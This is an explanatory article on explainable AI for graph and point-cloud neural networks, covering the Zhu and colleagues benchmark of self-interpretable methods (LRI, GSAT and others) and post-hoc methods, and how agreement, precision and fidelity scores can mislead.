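# Do self-interpretable models give explanations that match the decisive features better than post-hoc explanations do?

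## Built-in and post-hoc explanations, decisive and sensitive features

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies how to explain a model in terms people can understand. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which turn an input such as a photograph or a molecule into a prediction through many steps of arithmetic. Even when a network can classify molecules almost perfectly, a chemist may not be able to tell which atoms determined its predictions. A common kind of explanation addresses this problem by highlighting parts of the input, such as particular atoms, pixels or words.

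A developer can build a network that produces an explanation with every prediction, or can train an ordinary network first and apply a separate explanation method later. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, compared thirteen methods of both kinds on four datasets from particle physics and biochemistry. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025 as *Towards unveiling sensitive and decisive patterns in explainable AI*. The aim was to learn which methods find the features that make the correct answer correct. These are easily confused with the features a particular network responds to.

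### Two ways to obtain importance scores

In the data that Zhu and colleagues used, each input is a point cloud, a set of points with positions in space and some other properties. The points may be the atoms of a molecule or the spots where particles hit a detector. An explanation gives every point an importance score. To select points, one sorts them by score and keeps the top share, for instance the highest 20%. Only the order of the scores matters, so methods can be compared even though one method's scores may be gradients and another's probabilities.

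Standard training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its average error on labelled examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" is the expected error and "empirical" means that the error is averaged over the available examples. The objective doesn't specify which points the network should use. If two fragments of a molecule predict the label equally well in the training data, a network can reach the same low error by relying on either one or on a mixture of the two.

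A self-interpretable model has an extra component, trained together with the classifier, that scores the points. The model then produces a built-in explanation along with each prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats producing both at once as a key property of these models, which are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". The survey also covers networks that explain their predictions with concepts, typical examples or logical rules. The five self-interpretable methods in the benchmark all score input points. ASAP takes its scores from attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on different points. CIGA looks for patterns whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. VGIB and two versions of LRI (learnable randomness injection) restrict the information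 that reaches the classifier; LRI does so by adding noise to input points and learning which ones must stay clean.

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing its weights. Zhu and colleagues tested eight such methods. Several come from work on graph neural networks (GNNs), which process nodes and the links between them. GNNs suit point clouds once neighbouring points are linked.

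Gradient-based methods rest on the rate at which the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies this rate by the input value itself, and GradCAM does the same with values from inside the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the rates along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

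F is the model's output, i indexes the input values, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the input and the baseline.

GNNLRP is a decomposition method that passes the prediction score back from the output, layer by layer, and assigns it to the paths through the graph that contributed to the prediction. Three other methods mask parts of the input and record how the output changes. GNNExplainer learns a separate soft mask for each input, PGExplainer trains one generator that makes masks for all inputs, and SubgraphX looks for the most influential group of points with Monte Carlo tree search. PGM-Explainer fits a simpler surrogate (a probabilistic graphical model) to the network's behaviour around one input and draws the explanation from the surrogate.

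These methods differ in what they measure. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, while a mask can remove a point entirely, and a network may respond strongly to one of these changes and barely to the other.

### Decisive and sensitive features

Decisive features are the parts of an input that determine its correct label, regardless of which model is trained on the task. The benchmark marks each point 1 if it belongs to the decisive features and 0 if it does not. Zhu and colleagues use these marks only to evaluate explanations and never give them to the models. In SynMol, a dataset of molecules, the marked points are the atoms in two chemical groups that determine the label. In PLBind, which concerns drugs binding to proteins, they are the amino acids near the binding site.

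Sensitive features belong to a model. Write C for the whole input, S for a subset of its points and f for the model's output. Zhu and colleagues give two criteria for the influence of S:

- Removal: taking S away should change the prediction a lot, so |f(C) − f(C without S)| should be large.
- Isolation: keeping S alone should preserve the prediction, so |f(C) − f(S)| should be small.

They combine the two by subtraction. The sensitive features are the subset, within some limit on its size, that maximises

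|f(C) − f(C without S)| − |f(C) − f(S)|.

Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.95 of belonging to the positive class. Removing a certain fragment lowers the probability by 0.80, to 0.15, while keeping only that fragment lowers it by 0.05, to 0.90. The fragment's score is the first drop minus the second, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is high.

The subtraction matters when features work together. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 when two fragments are both present and 0.15 otherwise. Removing one fragment changes the prediction by 0.80, and so does keeping only that fragment. Subtracting one change from the other gives each fragment a score of zero, while the pair scores 0.80. The scores are the same for a model that needs just one of the two fragments, because its prediction doesn't change when one is removed or when only one is kept. A single score per atom cannot distinguish a model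 that needs both fragments from one that needs either.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) report in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that language-model researchers use the same two tests under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both tests have the practical weakness that removing part of an input can make it malformed. For example, a molecule with an atom missing may violate the rules of chemistry, and the prediction may change for that reason rather than because the atom was important.

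### One molecule, four cases

Acetophenone is a small molecule with a ring of six carbon atoms, a carbonyl group (a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom) and one more carbon atom. In an invented task, a molecule is positive exactly when it contains a carbonyl group. Nearly all the training molecules with a carbonyl group also have such a ring, and nearly all the others lack one. The carbonyl group is the decisive feature, but the ring predicts the label almost as well because the two usually occur together.

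A model that uses the carbonyl group and a model that uses the ring both classify acetophenone as positive. Only the first classifies acetone correctly, because acetone has the carbonyl group but no ring. If the training and test data contain hardly any molecules like acetone, the two models will have nearly the same test accuracy.

An explanation of either model's prediction for acetophenone may mark the carbonyl group or the ring, so there are four combinations of model and explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used.

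| The model uses | The explanation marks | Faithful to the model? | Agrees with the decisive features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the carbonyl group | the carbonyl group | yes | yes |
| the carbonyl group | the ring | no | no |
| the ring | the ring | yes | no |
| the ring | the carbonyl group | no | yes |

Anyone who compares explanations only with the annotated atoms sees just the last column. High agreement may come from a good model with a faithful explanation, or from an unfaithful explanation that displays the carbonyl group when the model uses the ring. Low agreement may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation.

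McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) encountered the second ambiguity in their experiments for *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*. They wrote sixteen labelling rules, each requiring the presence or absence of certain chemical groups, and trained two kinds of network on molecules from a public database, balancing the data so that every combination of the relevant groups appeared equally often. One rule, the source of SynMol, required both a carbonyl group and an unbranched alkane (a straight chain of carbon atoms). A graph network classified the held-out molecules perfectly under this rule, but agreement between its Integrated Gradients scores and the atoms named in the rule reached only 79 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

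To find out whether the network or the explanation was wrong, they edited molecules at the atoms with unexpected scores. One rule did not mention carbonyl groups, but Integrated Gradients put weight on a carbonyl carbon in a molecule that the network had classified correctly. When they changed the carbonyl's double bond to a single bond, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of the positive class fell from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such edit for every rule on which agreement was not high, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. This corresponds to the case in the example where the model used the ring and the explanation correctly marked it.

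These edits are better evidence than the agreement score because they test the model directly. They also give some support for the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients, which McCloskey and colleagues otherwise assumed. But one successful edit per rule doesn't show that all the scores the method assigned are faithful. A network may also use the correct group and a correlated fragment together, a case the table doesn't include. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for a related reason. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails.

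Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by human-provided correct answers. These answers describe what a model *should* do, so an explanation that matches them may only be plausible, meaning convincing to people. The warning also applies to SynMol, even though its marked atoms are more than human opinion because the labelling rule makes them decisive. The rule determines the labels but not how a network arrives at them.

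Which column matters depends on the user's goal. A chemist who hopes to learn which group causes a property wants explanations that agree with the decisive features, and an unfaithful explanation would still be useful if it happened to mark the right atoms. Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs faithfulness, so the danger for them is the case in the last row of the table.

### The dispute over the two approaches

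The best-known case for built-in explanations is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which objects to using opaque models with post-hoc explanations in areas such as parole and medicine. Rudin argues that if an explanation captured everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and the original would be unnecessary. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. In her view, models that are interpretable from the start provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute.

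An explanation may reproduce a model's predictions and still include the wrong features. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, although the model never uses race.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against surrogates that stand in for a whole model. It is weaker against importance scores, because a statement such as "these atoms mattered more than those" can be true while leaving out nearly everything about how the model reached its prediction. Rudin objects that such scores leave out too much. In one example, the image regions highlighted to explain "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

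It is also unclear how much of this defence applies to the self-interpretable networks in the benchmark. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules that a judge could read in full, whereas a network with a scoring component attached is still mostly opaque. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about attention weights, which show how a network combines its intermediate values. Earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words into each value, so a high weight need not mean that the corresponding word was important. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued more generally that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs proof, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

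Madsen and colleagues describe two rival paradigms, one holding that only models designed for explanation can be explained and the other that black boxes can be explained too, though with difficulty. They find few successes in either. Post-hoc importance methods disagree with one another, and their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. Among other solutions, Madsen and colleagues propose training models so that explanations become faithful, or at least so that researchers can measure whether they are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem and reports that researchers still rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

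### The argument from post-hoc agreement

Zhu and colleagues brought the two approaches together in one experiment. They applied post-hoc methods to models trained with LRI and to standard models of the same architectures, and compared the resulting scores with the annotated atoms and detector hits. Agreement was mostly higher for the LRI models. They took this as support for the claim that such models are "inherently sensitive to decisive patterns". The reasoning has three premises:

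1. The annotated features decide the label.
2. Post-hoc methods reveal what a model is sensitive to.
3. Post-hoc methods agree better with the annotation on self-interpretable models than on standard models.

The conclusion is that self-interpretable models rely on the decisive features.

The first premise holds in SynMol because the labelling rule specifies the groups. It is less certain in PLBind, where an amino acid can lie near the binding site without contributing much to the binding. The third premise has to be measured, and it supports at most a comparison. Self-interpretable models may rely on the decisive features more than standard models do and still rely on other features as well.

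The argument depends most on the second premise, that post-hoc explanations are always faithful. If they are, and the explanation for acetophenone shifts from marking the ring to marking the carbonyl group, then the new model uses the carbonyl group where the old one used the ring. If they are not, both models may have used the carbonyl group, and the post-hoc method may have failed on the old model and succeeded on the new one.

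## How agreement with decisive features is scored, and when the score misleads

For three of their four datasets, Zhu and colleagues used Interpretation ROC-AUC to measure how well an explanation agrees with the annotated features. This score depends only on the order in which the explanation ranks the points.

### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Take one decisive point and one other point from the same input. The explanation ranks this pair correctly if the decisive point has the higher importance score. The agreement score is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, with a tie counting as half:

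agreement = 100 × (correct pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (decisive points × other points)

Suppose a molecule has ten atoms, three of them decisive. An explanation gives the decisive atoms scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the other seven atoms 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing each decisive atom with each of the other seven gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The decisive atom with 0.9 outranks all seven others, the one with 0.7 outranks six, and the one with 0.4 outranks five. The explanation therefore ranks 18 of the 21 pairs correctly, or 85.7%.

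An explanation gets 50 if it gives every atom the same score, and averages 50 if it assigns scores at random. A result below 50 means that the decisive atoms tend to rank lower than the rest. GNNExplainer averaged 26 on SynMol when Zhu and colleagues applied it to Point Transformer, one of the benchmark's three network architectures, so reversing its rankings would have given 74.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of decisive points selected against the share of other points selected by mistake as the cut-off for selection is lowered. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* that the AUC equals the probability that a random decisive point ranks above a random other point.

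They also warn that the area can be misleadingly high when decisive points are rare. Suppose a particle detector records 1,000 hits, ten of them decisive, and an explanation ranks ten other hits first and the ten decisive hits next. Each decisive hit outranks 980 of the 990 others, so the agreement score is 99.0 out of 100. Yet a physicist who inspects the ten top-ranked hits will find none of the decisive ones. Precision, the share of selected points that are decisive, averages only about 0.33 over the ten cut-offs that each add one decisive hit, where 1 would be perfect.

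For PLBind, the protein dataset, Zhu and colleagues measured precision directly. Precision@20 is the percentage of the 20 top-ranked amino acids that belong to the decisive features:

Precision@20 = 100 × (decisive points among the top 20) / 20

If 13 of the 20 lie near the binding site, the score is 65. The order within the top 20 doesn't affect the score, and neither does anything ranked lower.

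The chance level for Precision@20 depends on how much of each protein the annotation covers. On PLBind it seems to be about 45. GNNLRP applied to Point Transformer scores 45.4 there, and the same combination ranks points no better than chance on the other three datasets. ASAP scores 45.1 with two of the architectures, with no variation between training runs. A Precision@20 of 60 on PLBind is therefore a modest result.

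### Measuring dependence on the selected points

Agreement and precision compare an explanation with an annotation and don't use the model's predictions. Fidelity measures how much those predictions depend on the points an explanation selects. Researchers can calculate fidelity without knowing the decisive features, so it is the usual choice for real data.

The model classifies every input three times: whole, without the selected points (say, the top 20%), and with nothing but those points. Zhu and colleagues define

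Fidelity+ = accuracy on whole inputs − accuracy without the selected points

Fidelity− = accuracy on whole inputs − accuracy on the selected points alone

Fidelity = (Fidelity+ − Fidelity− + 1) / 2

In *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for testing explanations of graph networks, Kenza Amara and colleagues associate Fidelity+ with explanations that are necessary for the prediction and Fidelity− with explanations that are sufficient for it. A good explanation has high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−.

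Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 molecules correctly. It classifies 60 correctly without the selected atoms and 85 with only those atoms. Fidelity+ is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, Fidelity− is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, and the combined fidelity is (0.35 − 0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.625, or 62.5 on a scale of 100. The accuracy on whole molecules cancels out, so a combined fidelity of 50 means the model does equally well with only the selected atoms and with only the remaining ones.

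The result depends on the number of points selected. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement at eight selection sizes, from 20% to 90% of the input, and plotted fidelity against size. Fidelity AUC is the area under that curve.

Sensitive features are defined by how much the model's output changes, but these Fidelity formulas count only whether the predicted label is correct. Assuming a cut-off of 0.5, if removing a fragment lowers a positive molecule's predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still classifies it correctly and the change adds nothing to Fidelity+, whereas a drop to 0.45 counts in full.

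Fidelity also measures how well an explanation matches one particular model. Zhu and colleagues caution against using it to rank post-hoc methods against self-interpretable ones, because a self-interpretable method trains a new model and its explanations describe that model rather than the original.

### Annotated features that a model does not need

The argument from post-hoc agreement depends on the annotated features deciding the label. Graph researchers have long relied on a similar premise. They plant a motif (a small pattern of linked nodes) in a random graph, let it determine the label, and check whether explanations highlight it.

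In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) favoured planted motifs over removal tests, because removing one motif changes nothing if the graph contains another that is enough for the same label. But they found that the existing planted-motif datasets could mislead as well. Chaszczewicz (2023) describes their argument in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

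One fault is redundant evidence, where part of the motif is enough to predict the label. The most popular motif is a house, made of a square of four nodes and a fifth node that forms a triangle on top. Himmelhuber and colleagues showed that the square or the triangle alone can be enough to predict the label, although the annotation marks the whole house.

A perfectly faithful explanation can score below 100 on agreement when the network uses only part of the house. Suppose a network uses only the triangle, and the explanation gives the triangle's three nodes a score of 1 and every other node 0. Each triangle node outscores every node outside the house, while the other two house nodes tie with every node outside it. The agreement score is therefore 100 × (3 + 2 × ½) / 5 = 80. The same calculation gives 90 for a network that uses only the square.

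More realistic data can have the same problem. In ActsTrack, one of the two particle-physics datasets in the benchmark, the task is to predict whether a Z boson decayed into two muons, and the annotation marks the detector hits that the muons left. Tau3Mu does the same for a tau particle that decays into three muons. The muons determine the label, but a network may be able to recognise a muon's track from only some of its hits. In SynMol, a network may also need only a few carbon atoms to recognise an alkane chain. The premise can therefore be true of the annotated points as a group but false of many individual points, which the agreement score counts one by one.

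A network may also ignore a motif because it predicts one class by default, which Faber and colleagues describe as learning a bias term. In the synthetic dataset BA-HouseGrid, every graph contains either a house or a grid. A network can classify the graphs by detecting only grids and predicting "house" when there are none. If an explanation of a "house" prediction then marked the house, it would match the annotation perfectly but be unfaithful to the network.

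High agreement can be equally uninformative. Personalised PageRank measures how closely the nodes of a graph connect to a chosen starting node. It uses only the graph's links, not the neural network being explained, so it cannot explain anything that network does. Yet it scored best on the synthetic benchmarks in *GraphFramEx*. Those benchmarks involved classifying single nodes, and when a node belongs to a house motif, many of the nodes closest to it belong to the same motif, so a method that favours nearby nodes will find most of it.

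To avoid these faults, Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to Chaszczewicz, no explanation method did well on all three.

Even with better data, a trained network may not use the planted motif. For that reason, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in their graph-explanation benchmark *BAGEL*, object to calling agreement with human-provided reasons "accuracy". They call it "plausibility" and treat it as a test of the model, assuming the explanations are faithful.

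To test explanations, researchers have proposed changing the training data in a way that visibly changes the network's behaviour. They take misclassified nodes, link each one to training nodes with the same correct label, and retrain the network. If the network now classifies a node correctly, the added links probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should include them. This is stronger evidence than a planted motif provides, because the corrected prediction suggests that the network uses the links.

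Monti and colleagues (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, replace the trained network with simple classifiers whose logic they wrote themselves. They can prove which features can change a classification, so they know what a faithful explanation must contain. However, these classifiers are less realistic, and an explainer that succeeds on one with three or four rules may still fail on a neural network with thousands of weights.

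### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Fidelity requires no annotation, but measuring it involves removing parts of an input. This can change a prediction simply because what remains is malformed and unlike the training data, or "out-of-distribution". Graphs are especially prone to this problem because a link is either present or absent, and deleting one can split a graph in two.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports the effect in a network trained to recognise toxic molecules. In the network's internal representations, the fragments that explanations had selected from toxic molecules lay closer to whole non-toxic molecules than to whole toxic ones. The network therefore classified these valid toxic fragments as non-toxic.

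They then treated the annotation itself as an explanation and measured its fidelity, meaning how well the annotated part alone preserved the network's prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fidelity was only about 0.5 on four of the five annotated datasets. Random scores did best on one dataset, and on another, made from handwritten digits, the best-scoring explanation marked everything except the annotated part. Either these networks did not rely on the annotated features, or the isolated fragments disrupted their predictions, and fidelity cannot distinguish between the two. The "decisive-induced fidelity" reported by Zhu and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because they computed it by applying the fidelity test to their own annotation.

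Amara and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity with further training. They deleted the 10% of links ranked highest by an explanation, fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs, measured its accuracy on reduced test graphs, and repeated the process with larger shares. Fine-tuning gets the network used to incomplete graphs, so any remaining loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. This worked as intended on BA-HouseGrid. Accuracy without fine-tuning fell even when they deleted the irrelevant links first. After fine-tuning, it held steady when those links were deleted first and fell sharply when they deleted the annotated links.

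The choice of test changed which explainers looked good. Gradient-based methods beat GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on the ordinary fidelity measure, but on all but one dataset they did worse after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning, however, changes the network that the explanation described. Suppose the original network relies on a carbonyl group, and a ring predicts the label almost as well. Once the carbonyl group is deleted, fine-tuning can teach the network to use the ring instead, and its accuracy will barely fall. The explanation would then score poorly even though it was faithful. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated links can hide a loss in this way. They also found that, on all but one dataset, deleting random links did about as much damage as deleting the annotated ones, so the test often separates good explanations from bad ones only weakly. They recommend it as an occasional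 check on other measures, partly because of the computation that retraining requires.

Another approach replaces the unselected parts instead of deleting them. Rathee and colleagues keep the selected feature values, replace the others with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, and record how often the predicted label stays the same. Each substituted value is realistic, but the combination may not be, and the links between nodes don't change. HPME, an explanation method by Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to links by replacing pieces of a graph's structure so that the altered graph still resembles the training data. Image researchers have developed an "in-domain" deletion score for the same purpose.

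The drawback of replacement compared with deletion is that the new part may contain evidence about the label. If the replacement fragment in a molecule happens to include a carbonyl group, the prediction may change because of that group.

### What a high or low score can show

An agreement score depends on the dataset, the model and the explainer, so a single score is weak evidence about any one of them. Chaszczewicz describes a comparison by Antonio Longa and colleagues in which the best explainer changed from one dataset to the next, and methods that worked well for some architectures failed for others.

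Fidelity can narrow down the possibilities. If agreement and fidelity are both high, the explanation has found annotated points on which the predictions depend, subject to the doubts about unnatural inputs. A gap between the two is harder to interpret. On ActsTrack, SubgraphX reached a Fidelity AUC of 92.0 for EGNN models, but its agreement score was 62.9. The models may depend on hits that the muons did not cause. They may also depend on only a few of the muon hits, in which case SubgraphX had little basis for ranking the rest highly.

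Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative. When two explainers score differently on the same model and data, the difference must come from the explainers. The higher-scoring explainer may still be the less faithful one, as PageRank's success shows.

The argument from post-hoc agreement relies on comparing two models with the same explainer and data. An explainer that ignores the model, such as PageRank, would give identical scores for both, so a consistent rise in agreement means the models differ in some way. But that difference isn't necessarily a shift from irrelevant features to decisive ones. If a standard network recognises houses by the triangle and a self-interpretable network uses the whole house, agreement under a perfectly faithful explainer can rise from 80 to 100, even though both networks relied only on decisive features.

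## How noise-trained models learn to mark important points

Zhu and colleagues base their argument on models trained with Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI), in which the network learns how much noise to add to each input point. The points with the least noise form the explanation. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the method and the four datasets used in the later benchmark. Siqi Miao and Pan Li also co-authored that benchmark, so two of LRI's developers helped test it on datasets they had introduced with it.

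An LRI model has two parts. The interpreter takes the clean point cloud and sets the noise for each point, and the classifier predicts the label from the noisy version. Training adjusts both parts at once.

### Deleting points

In LRI-Bernoulli, noise means deletion. Each training pass has four steps:

1. The interpreter gives every point v a keep-probability pᵥ between 0 and 1.
2. The model draws a mask mᵥ for each point, which is 1 with probability pᵥ and 0 otherwise.
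3. Points with a mask of 0 disappear, along with their links to neighbouring points.
4. The classifier predicts the label from what remains.

A draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation that allows the prediction error to change pᵥ. For each input, training minimises

cross-entropy(prediction, y) + β Σᵥ KL(Bern(pᵥ) ‖ Bern(α)).

Cross-entropy is the usual classification error, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label y. Bern(p) is the distribution of a mask that equals 1 with probability p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it equals

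p ln(p/α) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α)).

The constant α is the default probability of keeping a point, and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from it. Miao and colleagues tried 0.5 and 0.7 for α. They chose both constants by how well the model predicted labels on validation data, without using the annotated points.

With α = 0.5, the penalty for a point kept with probability p = 0.9 is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The penalty is ln 2 = 0.693 nats for a point that is always kept and zero at p = 0.5. Deleting a point nine times out of ten also carries a penalty of 0.368 nats, so the probability of keeping an irrelevant point settles near α rather than near zero.

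Suppose half the inputs are positive, and one point occurs in every positive input and in no negative one. At p = 0.5, the point is missing from half the positive inputs, and even the best possible classifier has an average cross-entropy of 0.477 nats. Always keeping the point reduces this to zero. The penalty for doing so averages 0.347β, because only half the inputs contain the point, so keeping it lowers the total loss even at β = 1. Always keeping a point unrelated to the label would incur the same penalty without reducing the cross-entropy.

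A point whose keep-probability stays at the default, α, is still visible in some training passes without a penalty. In ActsTrack a particle leaves 12 hits on average, so with α = 0.5 about six of them survive each pass. If six hits are enough to recognise a muon's track, training does not push the hits' keep-probabilities higher, and LRI-Bernoulli may fail to mark hits that the classifier uses.

### Moving points

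LRI-Gaussian keeps every point but randomly shifts its position. For each point v, the interpreter produces a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σᵥ, which controls how far and in which directions the point tends to move. The model then draws a displacement εᵥ from the normal distribution N(0, Σᵥ) and adds it to the point's coordinates rᵥ.

It then relinks neighbouring points using the new distances. The old links would reveal which points were originally close together, and the classifier could recover some of the information the noise was meant to hide. Choosing neighbours has no gradient either, so each link gets a weight that shrinks smoothly with distance. When Miao and colleagues left out the relinking step, explanation quality fell by up to 49% on ActsTrack and 23% on SynMol.

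The objective has the same form as before:

cross-entropy(prediction, y) + β Σᵥ KL(N(0, Σᵥ) ‖ N(0, σI)).

Here σI describes default noise of equal variance σ in every direction. The KL term for one point is

½ [tr(Σᵥ)/σ − 3 − ln(|Σᵥ|/σ³)],

where tr(Σᵥ) is the sum of the variances along the three axes and |Σᵥ| is the determinant, which measures the overall volume of the noise. Points with the smallest determinants rank as most important. Cutting the variance to a tenth of the default in all three directions costs 2.10 nats, but cutting it in only one direction costs 0.70. The model therefore has a reason to remove noise only in the directions that matter.

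In ActsTrack, a magnetic field bends each muon's track, and the curvature reflects the muon's momentum. Moving a hit along its track barely changes the curvature, but moving it sideways does. Miao and colleagues compared the longest axis of the learned noise with the muon's true direction of travel. At a field strength of 2 tesla, the average angle between them was 5.1 degrees, compared with 22.9 for a gradient-based estimate and 45 for random guessing. Since the models never received the directions as training labels, this is good evidence that the noise reflects geometry relevant to the task.

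### Why noise should stay on irrelevant points

Both objectives derive from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the clean input, C̃ the noisy one and Y the label, the aim is to minimise

−I(C̃; Y) + β I(C̃; C).

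The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises all information that passes through from the input. Neither can be computed directly for a large dataset. Miao and colleagues prove that the LRI objectives are upper bounds on this quantity, apart from constants that don't affect training. Minimising the cross-entropy pushes the first term down, and minimising the KL penalty limits the second.

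This gives a reason to expect LRI to mark decisive features. These features determine the label, so a classifier that receives them without noise can reach the lowest possible error. Removing noise from any other point then increases the penalty without reducing the error, so the accurate solution with the lowest penalty keeps the decisive features clean and leaves the rest noisy.

But this reasoning assumes that no smaller set of points predicts the label equally well, when some of the decisive features may be enough. Miao and colleagues note that a model may classify ActsTrack events well after finding only one of the two muon tracks. Compression would then push the model to mark only that track, although the annotation covers both.

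A spurious cue, one that predicts the label without determining it, is a more serious problem. Suppose a group of six atoms decides the label, and the classifier can recognise the group only when all six are present. A single chlorine atom occurs in 99% of positive molecules and 1% of negative ones, and the two classes are equally common. With α = 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.05 per atom (a β of 1 spread over 20 atoms), always keeping the six atoms adds an average penalty of 0.104 nats and leaves no prediction error. Always keeping the chlorine adds a penalty of 0.017 and leaves a cross-entropy of 0.056, for a total of 0.073, so training favours the chlorine. With a weight ten times smaller, the totals are 0.010 for the group and 0.058 for the chlorine, so training favours the decisive group.

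The size of the group matters only because the LRI penalty, an upper bound on mutual information, adds a separate term for each point. The six atoms always occur together, so seeing all of them gives no more information than seeing one. A penalty based on exact mutual information would therefore be the same for the group as for the chlorine atom, and training would favor the group because it gives better predictions.

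SynMol could plausibly contain cues of this kind. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the dataset has many spurious correlations, even though its chemical groups are balanced.

### What the theorem about spurious cues assumes

The closest thing to a proof that such training finds decisive features comes from graph stochastic attention (GSAT), the predecessor of LRI. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) describes GSAT, which works like LRI-Bernoulli but deletes a graph's links instead of its points.

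Their theorem supposes that every graph G contains a subgraph G\* that determines the label through

Y = f(G\*) + ε,

where f is an invertible function and ε is random noise independent of G. It then states that, for any β from 0 to 1, choosing S = G\* maximises I(S; Y) − β I(S; G) among all subgraphs S. The proof rewrites this objective as a constant minus

(1 − β) I(G; Y | S) + β I(G; S | Y).

The first part is the information about the label that S lacks. The second is the information in S that the label does not determine. Neither can be negative, so any subgraph that makes both zero is optimal. G\* makes both zero because it lacks no information about the label and, since f is invertible, the label determines G\* exactly.

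Invertibility is a severe restriction because, with only two labels, it requires all positive graphs to contain the same decisive subgraph. This is not true in SynMol, where the alkane chains vary from molecule to molecule, or in ActsTrack, where every event has different muon tracks. The label then leaves G\* uncertain, so the second part is no longer zero and a less detailed subgraph may do better. Noisy labels cause the same problem, which the proof overlooks. If the noise ε makes it impossible to recover G\* from the label, an empty subgraph does better than G\* at β = 1.

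Even when the assumptions hold, G\* may not be the only optimum. If every training molecule with a carbonyl group had the same ring, and no other molecule had that ring, the ring would also make both parts zero.

*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies another limit. It concludes that the graph information bottleneck can handle spurious features that depend on the decisive features, but not those that depend on the label itself. Suppose a laboratory mislabels some molecules and then adds a marker according to the recorded label. The marker predicts the recorded label better than the chemistry does, so maximising information about the label brings the marker into the explanation. The GSAT theorem excludes this case by requiring the label noise to be independent of the graph.

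Experiments on GSAT also gave mixed results. In the synthetic dataset Spurious-Motif, a small pattern of nodes determines which of three classes a graph belongs to, while the rest of the graph correlates with the class during training. At the strongest correlation, adding GSAT to a network called GIN raised test accuracy from 38.6% to 44.2%, where guessing would give about 33%. Its agreement score was 72.0, down from 78.5 at the weakest correlation tested. With another network, PNA, GSAT reached an agreement score of 88.7 at the strongest correlation, but its accuracy was 57.0%, against 61.4% for PNA alone. Accuracy varied by about three points between runs, so the drop may be chance, but marking the right pattern did not improve PNA's predictions. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) builds on GSAT to address such correlations.

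### Three other ways to build an explanation into a model

Miao and colleagues designed LRI for point clouds. The benchmark's other self-interpretable methods were made for graphs, so Zhu and colleagues had to adapt them. Those methods have little in common except that they produce scores during prediction.

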